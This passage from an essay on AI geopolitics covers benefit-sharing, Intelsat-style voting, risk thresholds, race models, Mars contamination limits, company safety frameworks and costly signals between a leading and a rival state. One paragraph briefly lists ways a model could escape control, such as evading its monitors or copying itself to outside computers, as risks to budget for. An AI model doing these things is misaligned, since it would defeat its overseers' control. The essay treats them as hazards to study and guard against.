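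The Windfall Clause would do only a little to reassure a rival government. It binds companies rather than states, and the money would go to humanity in general, so the rival would have no claim of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the Clause might still make countries less hostile in competing for AI's benefits because, unlike most taxes, it could pay out across borders. They also worry that companies would escape it through loopholes or creative accounting. A critical reply, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the Clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers and give them more power than ordinary corporate governance would.

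### Richer but further behind

Governments also care about how they compare with one another. In the example above, the gift makes the rival eight and a half times richer, but its share of the two countries' combined income falls from 40% to 11%. If both spent the same fraction of their income on their armed forces, the leader would go from spending one and a half times as much as the rival to spending eight times as much. To restore the rival's share to 40%, the leader would have to hand over 39% of its income.

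If both states cared only about their relative position, any benefit the leading state shared would set it back by as much as it helped its rival. States have some reason to care about relative position. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom expects that a large enough gap in economic development would also create a gap in military power. A government may therefore like being eight times richer and still see the new balance of power as a threat to its survival.

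This doesn't rule out a bargain, since few governments care about rank alone. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest that people also value extra power less the more they have. Most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If governments felt the same way, each would value its own independence far more than a chance to rule the others. The leader could then give up dominance it did not much want so that the rival could keep the independence it valued highly. Some governments have plainly wanted more than independence, and a rival could not rule out that the leader's was one of them. Still, this is a reason for the leader to look for ways to share control as well as income.

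### Who would own and run a shared project

One model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states fund it together, each has one vote on its council, and there are no profits to divide because the laboratory publishes its science. In an AI version, the council could presumably stop a dangerous experiment, and the members would have to agree separately on how to divide any income. A rival's scientists could work inside the project and judge the risk of an accident for themselves. But they would also work close to the model weights, and *Open Global Investment* points out that secrets would be hard to keep with staff from nearly 200 countries. Equal votes are also a problem, because a great power would have no more say than a small one.

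American officials wanted to avoid equal votes when they founded Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat worked. Countries invested capital and paid for the service they used, and they received a return on their investment and access to the technology. Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of the service. The United States had 60.1% at first, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

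The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not always act alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. Under a new agreement that took effect in 1973, the American share of the vote could not exceed 40%.

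Intelsat shows that a leading state may choose to give up some control, since the United States had a commanding lead in the technology and faced little foreign pressure to share it. But the United States gave up that control to its allies. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall them. One purpose of the scheme was to win a propaganda victory over the Soviets, who launched their own smaller network in 1971. The Americans also expected their technological lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to make that trade.

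Forethought's work-in-progress draft *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10% without having to join, and other members could buy the remaining 23%. Profits would be divided in proportion to equity. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States.

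China could join this project but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. Its free share of the equity would be only about 1%, although it could buy more. Even if it bought everything on sale, the United States and the other founders would still hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. China could block one only if at least one founder did not vote with the others. It would get profits, some access to AI systems and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but no access to the shutdown switches. The design protects America's allies from the United States quite well, but it does much less for China, the state most able to sabotage the project.

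Bostrom's open global investment model relies on ordinary company law instead of a new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world. Rival governments could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% per country. Shareholders would receive the after-tax profits, but the votes could be distributed differently. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would cast 91% of the votes. A country that owned a fifth of the company in Class A shares would receive a fifth of the profits and cast less than 2% of the votes.

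The host government would hold most of the power to stop the project. It could block a product or halt development until the company met the government's safety standards. Other governments could regulate sales in their own countries or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom also mentions a more speculative arrangement that would let several countries jointly disable critical hardware remotely. He thinks owning shares might make rivals somewhat less willing to race. But he concedes that China might pursue its own project even if it had invested heavily in the American one and trusted Washington to respect its property, because the United States could still restrict exports of the technology.

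### Why a rival may prefer a veto to a payment

A leader that set out to dominate its rival could stop the payments when the rival most needed help. A veto could protect the rival earlier, by requiring its consent before the leader became powerful enough to dominate it.

In the model above, a rival that sees a 40% chance of domination, and whose attack is sure to work, will wait only if it gets a share of about 35, even with the accident risk cut to 1%. If a veto lowered the chance of domination to 26%, a share of 10 would be enough. But a rival that put the chance at only 5% would already have little fear of domination, so it might prefer the money to a veto.

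A veto also eases the rival's fear of an accident, because the rival can block a training run it considers too dangerous. The veto can bring the rival money too, since it can withhold consent until the leader offers better terms.

The leader has good reason to worry about giving a rival a veto, because the rival could demand more at every step or keep objecting until its own project had caught up. If the veto were only a promise, the leader might ignore it at the decisive moment. Enforcing it with a shutdown switch would give the rival a means of blackmail.

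A right to delay would be less risky for the leader. Intelsat's 60-day rule let the European members delay some decisions but not block them permanently. A similar rule could let a rival pause each new stage of an intelligence recursion for 60 days. If the recursion ran at ten times the old pace of progress, each pause would hold back advances that would have taken about 20 months at the old pace. The rival could slow the shift in power this way but not prevent it, and a slower shift gives the rival less reason to attack.

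## What would an agreement on risk tolerance contain?

A right to pause the leading project is easier to use if both states have agreed beforehand what would justify a pause. For that they need a *risk threshold*, a level of risk above which a project must stop or add safeguards. They would have to choose the level and decide whether it applies to each project separately or to all projects combined. They would also need a way to tell when the risk had reached that level, but nobody knows how to measure the chance of losing control of an AI.

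### Compton's three in a million

Hendrycks and colleagues write that if several powers each accepted a double-digit risk of losing control, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". They attribute to Compton a limit of three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times higher, so it matters whether he really set that limit.

The figure comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, 14 years after the test. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* credits her article with bringing the story to the public. Accounts of what she wrote differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton insisted on a chance below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million,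 about a ninth as high. Compton's own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes his conversation with Oppenheimer but gives no number.

The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Scientific American that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Time reported that, after the war, he assured a Senate committee that this was extremely unlikely. He based his confidence on a physical argument, that burning air would lose energy faster than it released it, rather than on an estimate of the odds.

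The date of the conversation also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues place it after Germany's defeat, when the race was over, which suits their contrast with an AI race. But Nautilus places it earlier, when Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and felt they had to build theirs first. In Buck's account, Compton said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity. If Nautilus and Buck are right, a race doesn't always make people reckless. However, a strict limit barely delayed the Manhattan Project, because the calculations showed that the bomb could meet it, while a strict limit on AI might delay the leader by years.

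### Why a race raises the risk people accept

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of how competition leads developers to take fewer safety precautions. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

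Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − e to the losing team, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses perfect safety, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. The follower will do so, because winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to it and letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. The leader then has to cut its safety as well.

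The leader is secure only once it has lowered its safety to 0.4. To win, the follower would then have to lower its own safety below 0.2, and it can get an expected payoff of 0.2 by letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). The leader therefore wins with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if the leader had won with perfect safety.

More generally, let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. The follower holds back when

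s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. That level is higher when the lead is longer or enmity is lower. Sharing benefits could lower enmity, because a follower that expects a share of the gains has less reason to hate losing. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the leader's safety doubles to 0.8 and the risk falls from 60% to 20%.

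Extra competitors raise the risk because the two leading teams are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on how much each unit of safety slows a team down. If safety slowed teams only slightly, even a team with a narrow lead could take many precautions and stay ahead.

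Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes effects in both directions, since a team may learn that the race is close or that its opponent is far behind. An agreement that required openness without limiting risk could therefore increase it.

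Other models make different assumptions about the effects of taking precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that takes precautions pays for them in every round and moves more slowly, but only a careless team risks a disaster. Teams also earn income during the race and divide it according to their speed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same model. The assumption that only careless teams risk disaster fits a company that might ruin itself with a faulty product better than it fits superintelligence, where an accident could also harm those who were careful.

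*Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats the danger as common to all firms and examines how far they push the technology before they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give in. An agreed stopping point would be most useful in this situation, provided each side could see when the other had reached it.

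*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between rivals can address the last two, but an impatient government might take more risk than its neighbours would like even without a competitor.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the competitive part. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game cannot show how a government would behave, but the result fits the model above, in which the follower's willingness to gamble forces the leader to gamble too. A limit that applied only to the leading project would leave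 the pressure from followers in place.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that restraint may be in a state's own interest, because racing increases the danger to the racer itself and makes its opponent more likely to race. They therefore reject the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models when a mutual pause would be in states' own interest. When the winner's advantage is smaller, less fear of losing control is enough to make a pause stable. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side is sure it could win, but this effect may disappear as evidence grows that it can be built.

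### Separate limits and shared limits

Suppose five projects each accept a 10% risk of disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

If five projects each carried a risk of three in a million, their combined risk would be only about 15 in a million. To keep the combined risk at 10%, each project would have to stay below about 2.1%.

The number of projects may be hard to control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most will never get near superintelligence, but if all 72 did and each ran a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one would be just over half.

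An agreement would also have to specify what the limit applies to. A limit of 1% for each generation of AI would allow a total risk of almost 10% over a recursion of ten generations. If the limit applied to each training run, a project could stay within it by splitting one large run into several small ones.

The risks may not be independent. If every project used the same flawed safety method, they might all fail together, and the total risk would be closer to that of a single project. The total risk would also be lower if the first success ended the race, because the other projects would never take their risks.

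The two states could bargain over how to divide a shared limit on risk. If they agreed on a total risk of 1% and each ran a project, each could take 0.5%. If the rival gave up its project, the leader could take the full 1%, and the rival could ask for a larger share of the benefits in return.

### How spacefaring nations divided a risk

Rival states have shared a numerical risk limit before. During the space race, scientists worried that one careless country could let microbes from its spacecraft spread across Mars and ruin everyone's search for life there.

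COSPAR, the international space research committee, adopted its first limits on contamination risk in 1964. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a lander was to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter was to have no more than a 3 in 100,000 chance of accidentally hitting a planet. A study group drew up these limits. Its parent body, COSPAR's Consultative Group, was more cautious and urged countries able to reach Mars to limit themselves to flybys for the time being.

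In 1969 COSPAR set an overall limit of one in a thousand on the chance of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration, which was to end in 1988. Each country received a fraction of the total and divided it among its own missions (Tennen 2002, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*). The Americans and the Soviets therefore had separate allowances, and neither needed the other's approval for each flight.

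Lawrence Hall, who ran NASA's quarantine programme, lists the American allocations in *Planetary Quarantine*. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, had an allowance of 45 in a million. The two Viking launches, which carried landers, had 100 in a million each, so together they had a fifth of the limit for the whole world. Hall notes that the method generally favoured orbiters and flybys, which could often meet their allowance with reliable guidance, without the expensive decontamination that landers needed.

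The Soviet Union took part, but its scientists had little role in choosing the original numbers. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, recall that each member of the 1964 study group gave his best estimate of every quantity in the formula, and that the group then argued until it agreed on a common figure. The Soviet member was ill and absent, but Soviet representatives sat on the executive council that approved the result.

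The Americans also knew little about what the Soviets were doing. Schalkowsky's *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities* (1966) relied partly on reports in *Spaceflight* and *Aviation Week* to estimate the danger from the Soviet Venus 3 probe. Murray, Davies and Eckman concluded in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that strict American limits were pointless if Soviet practice was looser. They wanted the United States to set its contribution to the contamination risk at some fraction of the Soviet one, and to accept cheaper sterilisation methods if the Soviets would not supply more information.

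Sagan and colleagues compared this to walking through a dry forest behind someone who has thrown a lighted match. His match might not start a fire, and it doesn't justify the people behind him throwing their own. Sagan and colleagues also thought the Soviets might be more careful if they saw the Americans taking care.

An AI project can lower the total risk by being more careful, even if its rival changes nothing. If two projects each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 19%. If one cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%. The case for cutting risk alone is weaker in a race, because the careful project may lose its lead to the careless one. Spacecraft sterilization was different, because skipping it would not have given the Soviet Union power over the United States.

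The numerical limit failed because the risk was difficult to estimate. The formula required the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. Hall reports that an American advisory board recommended 1 in 10,000 in 1970. In 1978, after the Viking landings, the National Research Council put the chance between 1 in 10 million and less than 1 in 10 billion, depending on the region. The new data justified some reduction, but the National Academies describe the values as subjective and disputed. Estimates made between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

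Tennen writes that with numbers that low, many missions no longer needed active decontamination. Scientists could relax the precautions by changing an estimate, without changing the official limit. In 1984 COSPAR replaced the overall limit with categories of mission, each with its own requirements. Its rules have never been legally binding. The American research institute IDA describes them as an accepted way, but not the only lawful way, to comply with the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to avoid harmful contamination.

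The precedent shows that Cold War rivals could divide a small allowance of risk between them. It is weaker evidence that either would have kept to its share if exceeding it had brought a large military advantage.

### Can anyone measure the chance of losing control?

The same difficulty would be worse for AI. The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an intelligence recursion might escape control. Testing cannot replace such a theory when the probabilities are very low. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below three in a million, a developer would need about a million independent trials without a failure. Even showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300, and the trials would have to be realistic enough to be dangerous themselves.

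The overall risk also depends on how likely the risk estimate is to be wrong. Suppose a safety team estimates the risk at three in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1,000 in a million, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make the general argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

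Engineers planning an early Mars mission ran into these problems. Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, admitted that no mathematical model could prove that the mission met its limit. Testing for such small probabilities would be too slow and expensive, and the chance that the engineers had overlooked an important route to contamination might be larger than the small allowance they had made for unforeseen problems.

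He still thought the exercise worth doing. The engineers had to list every route by which microbes could reach Mars, from leaking fuel to debris from a collision with a meteorite, and give each a small allowance of risk. Where they couldn't calculate a risk, the allowance guided their judgement. An AI project could do the same for the ways it might lose control of a model, such as the model evading its monitors or copying itself to outside computers. The rival's experts could then argue about particular weaknesses, which is easier than arguing about a single number.

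A rough estimate may also be good enough to rule out the worst gambles. If American experts put the risk at 5% and Chinese experts put it at 20%, both estimates would exceed a 1% limit. Rough estimates are much less useful for distinguishing a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. An agreement that set the limit at Compton's figure would probably either stop all work indefinitely or push experts to produce numbers that nobody believed.

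The harder problem is that a developer who wants to continue has a reason to prefer low estimates of the risk. Sagan and colleagues argued that when experts legitimately disagree, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to relax the standard. An AI agreement could follow this rule by letting a project proceed only if both states' experts thought its risk was within the limit. That would give the rival something close to a veto and the same temptation to stall.

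### Three ways to write the limit

The two states could avoid some of these arguments by basing the agreement on something easier to observe than a probability. They might agree to stop when an AI system gains a particular ability, or to follow certain procedures whatever the estimated risk.

| Form of limit | Example | When the project must stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No more than a 1% chance of losing control | When experts estimate a higher risk | Experts disagree and may have reasons to shade their estimates |
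| Capability | No AI that can do AI research without people | When tests show that ability | Tests may miss the ability or come too late |
| Procedure | At least 20% of computing power spent on safeguards | When the project skips the required step | The project can comply and still be dangerous |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a capability limit that bears directly on an intelligence recursion. If AI cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for example to four weeks, and keeps up that pace for several months, the company says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A rival would find this easier to assess than a probability, though it would need access to the company's internal models. But the rule has a drawback for a state afraid of being left behind, because the leader would already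 have gained several generations by the time it applied.

Requiring a minimum share of computing power for safeguards works differently, because it slows the project from the start. If progress were proportional to computing power and both countries used 20% of theirs for safeguards, both would slow by a fifth and neither would gain on the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when an industry splits into more competitors, its resources shift towards speed. A minimum share for safeguards would also counter that shift.

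It is hard to decide what counts as a safeguard. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, so a developer could meet much of its quota with work it would have done anyway. Such promises have a poor record even within one company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

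The most workable agreement would probably use all three forms. Both states could use capability tests to decide when to stop the project, required procedures to control how it restarts, and an estimate of the probability to help decide how strict to be. If the agreement stated only a probability, the two sides might never agree that anyone had broken it.

### The limits that exist today

Most current limits are promises by companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the document sets no penalty for ignoring them. Governments at the summit agreed only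 to work on shared thresholds, and China did not sign their statement.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is closer to law. Developers who sign it must define levels of risk for their most capable models, state in advance which levels are acceptable, and not proceed with a model that exceeds them. Loss of control is one of the risks they must assess. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers whether or not they sign. Neither the code nor the Act sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military or national security purposes, so it might not cover a government's superintelligence project.

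Chinese institutions have written similar documents. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025), by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, is also voluntary. It sets "red lines" that developers should never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns of losing control of AI but sets no numerical limit. Their resemblance to the Western documents would give negotiators a common vocabulary, but none of these texts requires the United States or China to stop a project of its own.

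Competition has already loosened some of the companies' promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would announce the change.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a promise from the original 2023 version to pause training if the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from stricter measures that it thought the whole industry should adopt. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The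 same pressure drives the leader to cut corners in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic could rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent, whereas a state that had signed a treaty would at least have to break it or withdraw publicly.

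## Why would a rival believe the leader's promises?

The leading state would have more reason to break an agreement as its project succeeded. The rival has to do its part early, by leaving the project alone while an attack could still stop it. The leader has to keep most of its promises later, when it may be strong enough to refuse. A rival that expects a refusal will ignore the promised benefits when it decides whether to attack.

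Patell and Guest examine this problem for the promise of restraint, with the United States as the leader. The United States could show that it does not want to dominate anyone, or it could ensure that it would not benefit from domination or could not achieve it. Showing good intentions is enough only if the rival's doubts are about what the leader wants. If success would tempt the leader to break its promise, the leader also has to change its own incentives.

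Patell and Guest argue that binding itself would benefit the United States as well as its adversary, because a war with a near-equal would do the country extreme harm even if it won. The United States made a similar choice at several points in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Two reasons for doubt

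Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the *power shift problem*. A state may behave well only because others can punish it, so its good record is weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could. Penalties that look large today may also become trivial. In the earlier example, the leading state's income rises from 30 to 1,500, so a guarantee worth half a year's income today would be worth only 1% of a year's income after it succeeds.

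The other difficulty is the *type shift problem*. In game theory, a player's "type" is what it privately wants, and most models assume it stays the same. But governments and the people in them change. No official has ever held the kind of power that superintelligence might bring, so a rival may assume that whoever gets it will want to use it.

Official statements can make a leader's promises harder to believe. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the second Trump administration's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power". A Chinese official who read that would have some reason to doubt a US promise not to use AI for domination. Regular diplomacy can help a little, because each meeting gives the rival newer evidence of what the leader wants. But a state can give diplomatic assurances without meaning to keep them. Mazarr, who wants the United States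 and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, thinks they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He sees such pledges as a base for further measures.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A dishonest state can make the same promise as an honest one, so a promise is more convincing if the state gives something up to make it or would lose something by breaking it. Political scientists call this a *costly signal*. Fearon described two kinds in 1997. A state can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, or tie its hands by ensuring that it will lose something if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified two more by asking when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

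The table shows what each kind would cost a leading state, where m is the size of the signal.

| Signal | Example | If the rival attacks | If the leader dominates the rival | If the leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break | 0 | m | 0 |
| Sunk costs | Money already spent on making AI respect other states' sovereignty | m | m | m |
| Instalment costs | A fixed commitment to keep spending that money | 0 | m | m |
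| Reducible costs | A deposit that the leader recovers if it behaves well | m | m | 0 |

Quek was mainly interested in threats. One of his examples of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters. The government pays for the shelters immediately, but they would make a war less costly, so it recovers part of the expense if it carries out its threat to fight. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of restraint, where the state recovers its money by not using its power.

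Quek also tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 out of 10. All four signals made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, although a threat to fight differs from a promise to hold back, and officials may be harder to convince than the public.

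### A game between the leader and the rival

Patell and Guest use a simple game to work out which signals could make restraint credible. It has three steps:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival knows only the odds. The leader chooses a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
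3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. It then either dominates the rival or holds back.

If the leader holds back, both sides get 0. If it dominates the rival, the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c. Domination gives an aggressive leader V_D and a restrained leader 0. Sending the signal also lowers the leader's payoff, as shown in the table.

Suppose the leader has tied its hands. When it gains the advantage, an aggressive leader can get V_D − m by dominating or 0 by holding back. It holds back only if

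V_D ≤ m.

If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, both types of leader send the signal, the rival waits, and both types hold back. The rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both behave the same way. The same condition applies to a deposit.

A sunk cost, by contrast, does not affect an aggressive leader's choice, because the leader loses m either way. It gets V_D − m if it dominates and −m if it holds back. A sunk cost could therefore reassure the rival only by revealing the leader's type, which would require a cost that a restrained leader would accept and an aggressive one would not.

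No sacrifice is small enough for a restrained leader to accept but too large for an aggressive one. Suppose a leader would lose c = 20 in a war, as in the earlier model, and an aggressive leader would gain V_D = 80 from domination. A restrained leader would give up at most 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 100, because it would avoid the war and also gain domination. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because an aggressive leader that is biding its time would accept larger instalments than a peaceful leader would.

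Patell and Guest find one situation in which a penalty could also reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of the rival building its own powerful AI that it would rather fight now than hold back later. If the penalty for domination were also at least V_D + c, or 100 in this example, that leader would refuse it and so reveal that it is aggressive. The rival would then attack, so the signal would identify the dangerous leader but would not prevent war.

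### How large a penalty could be

Public promises probably wouldn't convince a rival, because the leader would face too small a penalty for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. It would still have some reason to keep its word, since a government may prefer being admired and rich to ruling as a tyrant. But a rival would be unwise to rely on that preference for its survival.

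Nuclear retaliation would be a far larger penalty. Fearon, who doubts that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear power facing coercion over something important could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, a promise of restraint towards China would be quite believable, but China would also have less reason to fear domination. A rival needs the promise most if AI can overcome its nuclear deterrent, but then it could no longer impose this penalty.

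Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, considers whether the leader could reassure its rivals by leaving its AI facilities open to attack. This would work only if the rivals believed they could do enough damage to deter the leader. The American AI industry would be hard to expose this way because it is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

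### The chance that the leader changes its mind

A rival may trust the present government and still fear the next one. Suppose the rival is sure that the leader is restrained today, but sees a chance p that it will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. Suppose also that no penalty is large enough to stop an aggressive leader. Waiting then costs the rival pV_B on average, while attacking costs c. It waits only if

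p ≤ c/V_B.

With c at 20 and V_B at 100, as in the model above, the limit is 20%. If the leader had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the fifth year.

The limit is tighter if the rival has doubts about the leader now. If it is only 90% sure that the leader is currently restrained, it can accept at most an 11% chance that a restrained leader will later become aggressive. But the game assumes that attacks always work. If they work half the time, the limit on the total chance of facing an aggressive leader doubles to 40%. The game also leaves out accidents and shared benefits. In the earlier model, a rival that expected a share of 10 and an accident risk of only 1% would tolerate about a 27% chance of domination.

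A large enough penalty would solve this problem too, because it would deter even a newly aggressive leader. But the penalty would have to exceed what the most ambitious future government might gain from domination, and nobody negotiating today knows how much that would be.

Slowing the project gives the rival time to catch up, but it also leaves more time for elections and policy changes before the leader gains its advantage. A four-year delay to a US project would include a presidential election.

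Patell and Guest suggest ways to make policy harder to change. The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to strike first. The details of the law would matter, because a bill like one from 2014, which would have required consultation over combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons that involved no soldiers and ended within hours. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice of it to eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes delay notice.

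These measures would make a sudden change of policy harder and more visible, and might lower p by a few percentage points. That would be useful to a rival close to its limit, but it wouldn't satisfy one that expected a determined president to ignore the law.

### Deposits and hardware abroad

With *escrow*, the leader deposits money or other assets with a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. This doesn't depend on shame or on other countries' willingness to punish. In principle the deposit can be as large as the gain from domination, but Patell and Guest see several practical problems.

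The first problem is when the third party should return the deposit. If it does so on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait and attack the day after. A long delay would still help, since it would give the rival a known period of relative safety in which to negotiate or develop its own AI.

The size of the deposit is also hard to set. An amount large enough to deter a state made rich by superintelligence might be more than any government could afford beforehand. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the leader could stop adding to the deposit once it was strong enough, and a government willing to conquer China seems unlikely to be deterred by the loss of an artefact, even the original Declaration of Independence.

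The leader might also take the deposit back by force. The third party could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the third party at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

Computing hardware is a more promising deposit than cash. The leader could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and still use them over the internet, so it would not need a date for their return. If it attacked the rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Losing them would also remain a more serious penalty than losing cash, because computing power should stay useful to a state whose strength comes from AI.

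However, the threat is only as strong as the leader's dependence on those chips. A leader planning to cheat could build enough data centres at home first, so the agreement would have to limit the leader's domestic computing power too. The host would also need to be willing to act against a superpower. A close American ally might hesitate, while the United States would be unlikely to trust China or one of China's allies with them. A neutral country might suit both sides but would be easier to intimidate. Spreading the chips among several countries would reduce the chance that all of them gave in.

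### AI that refuses to help

Another approach is to make domination impossible rather than just deter it. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. If a rival were certain that the guarantee would hold, it would not need to know the leader's intentions.

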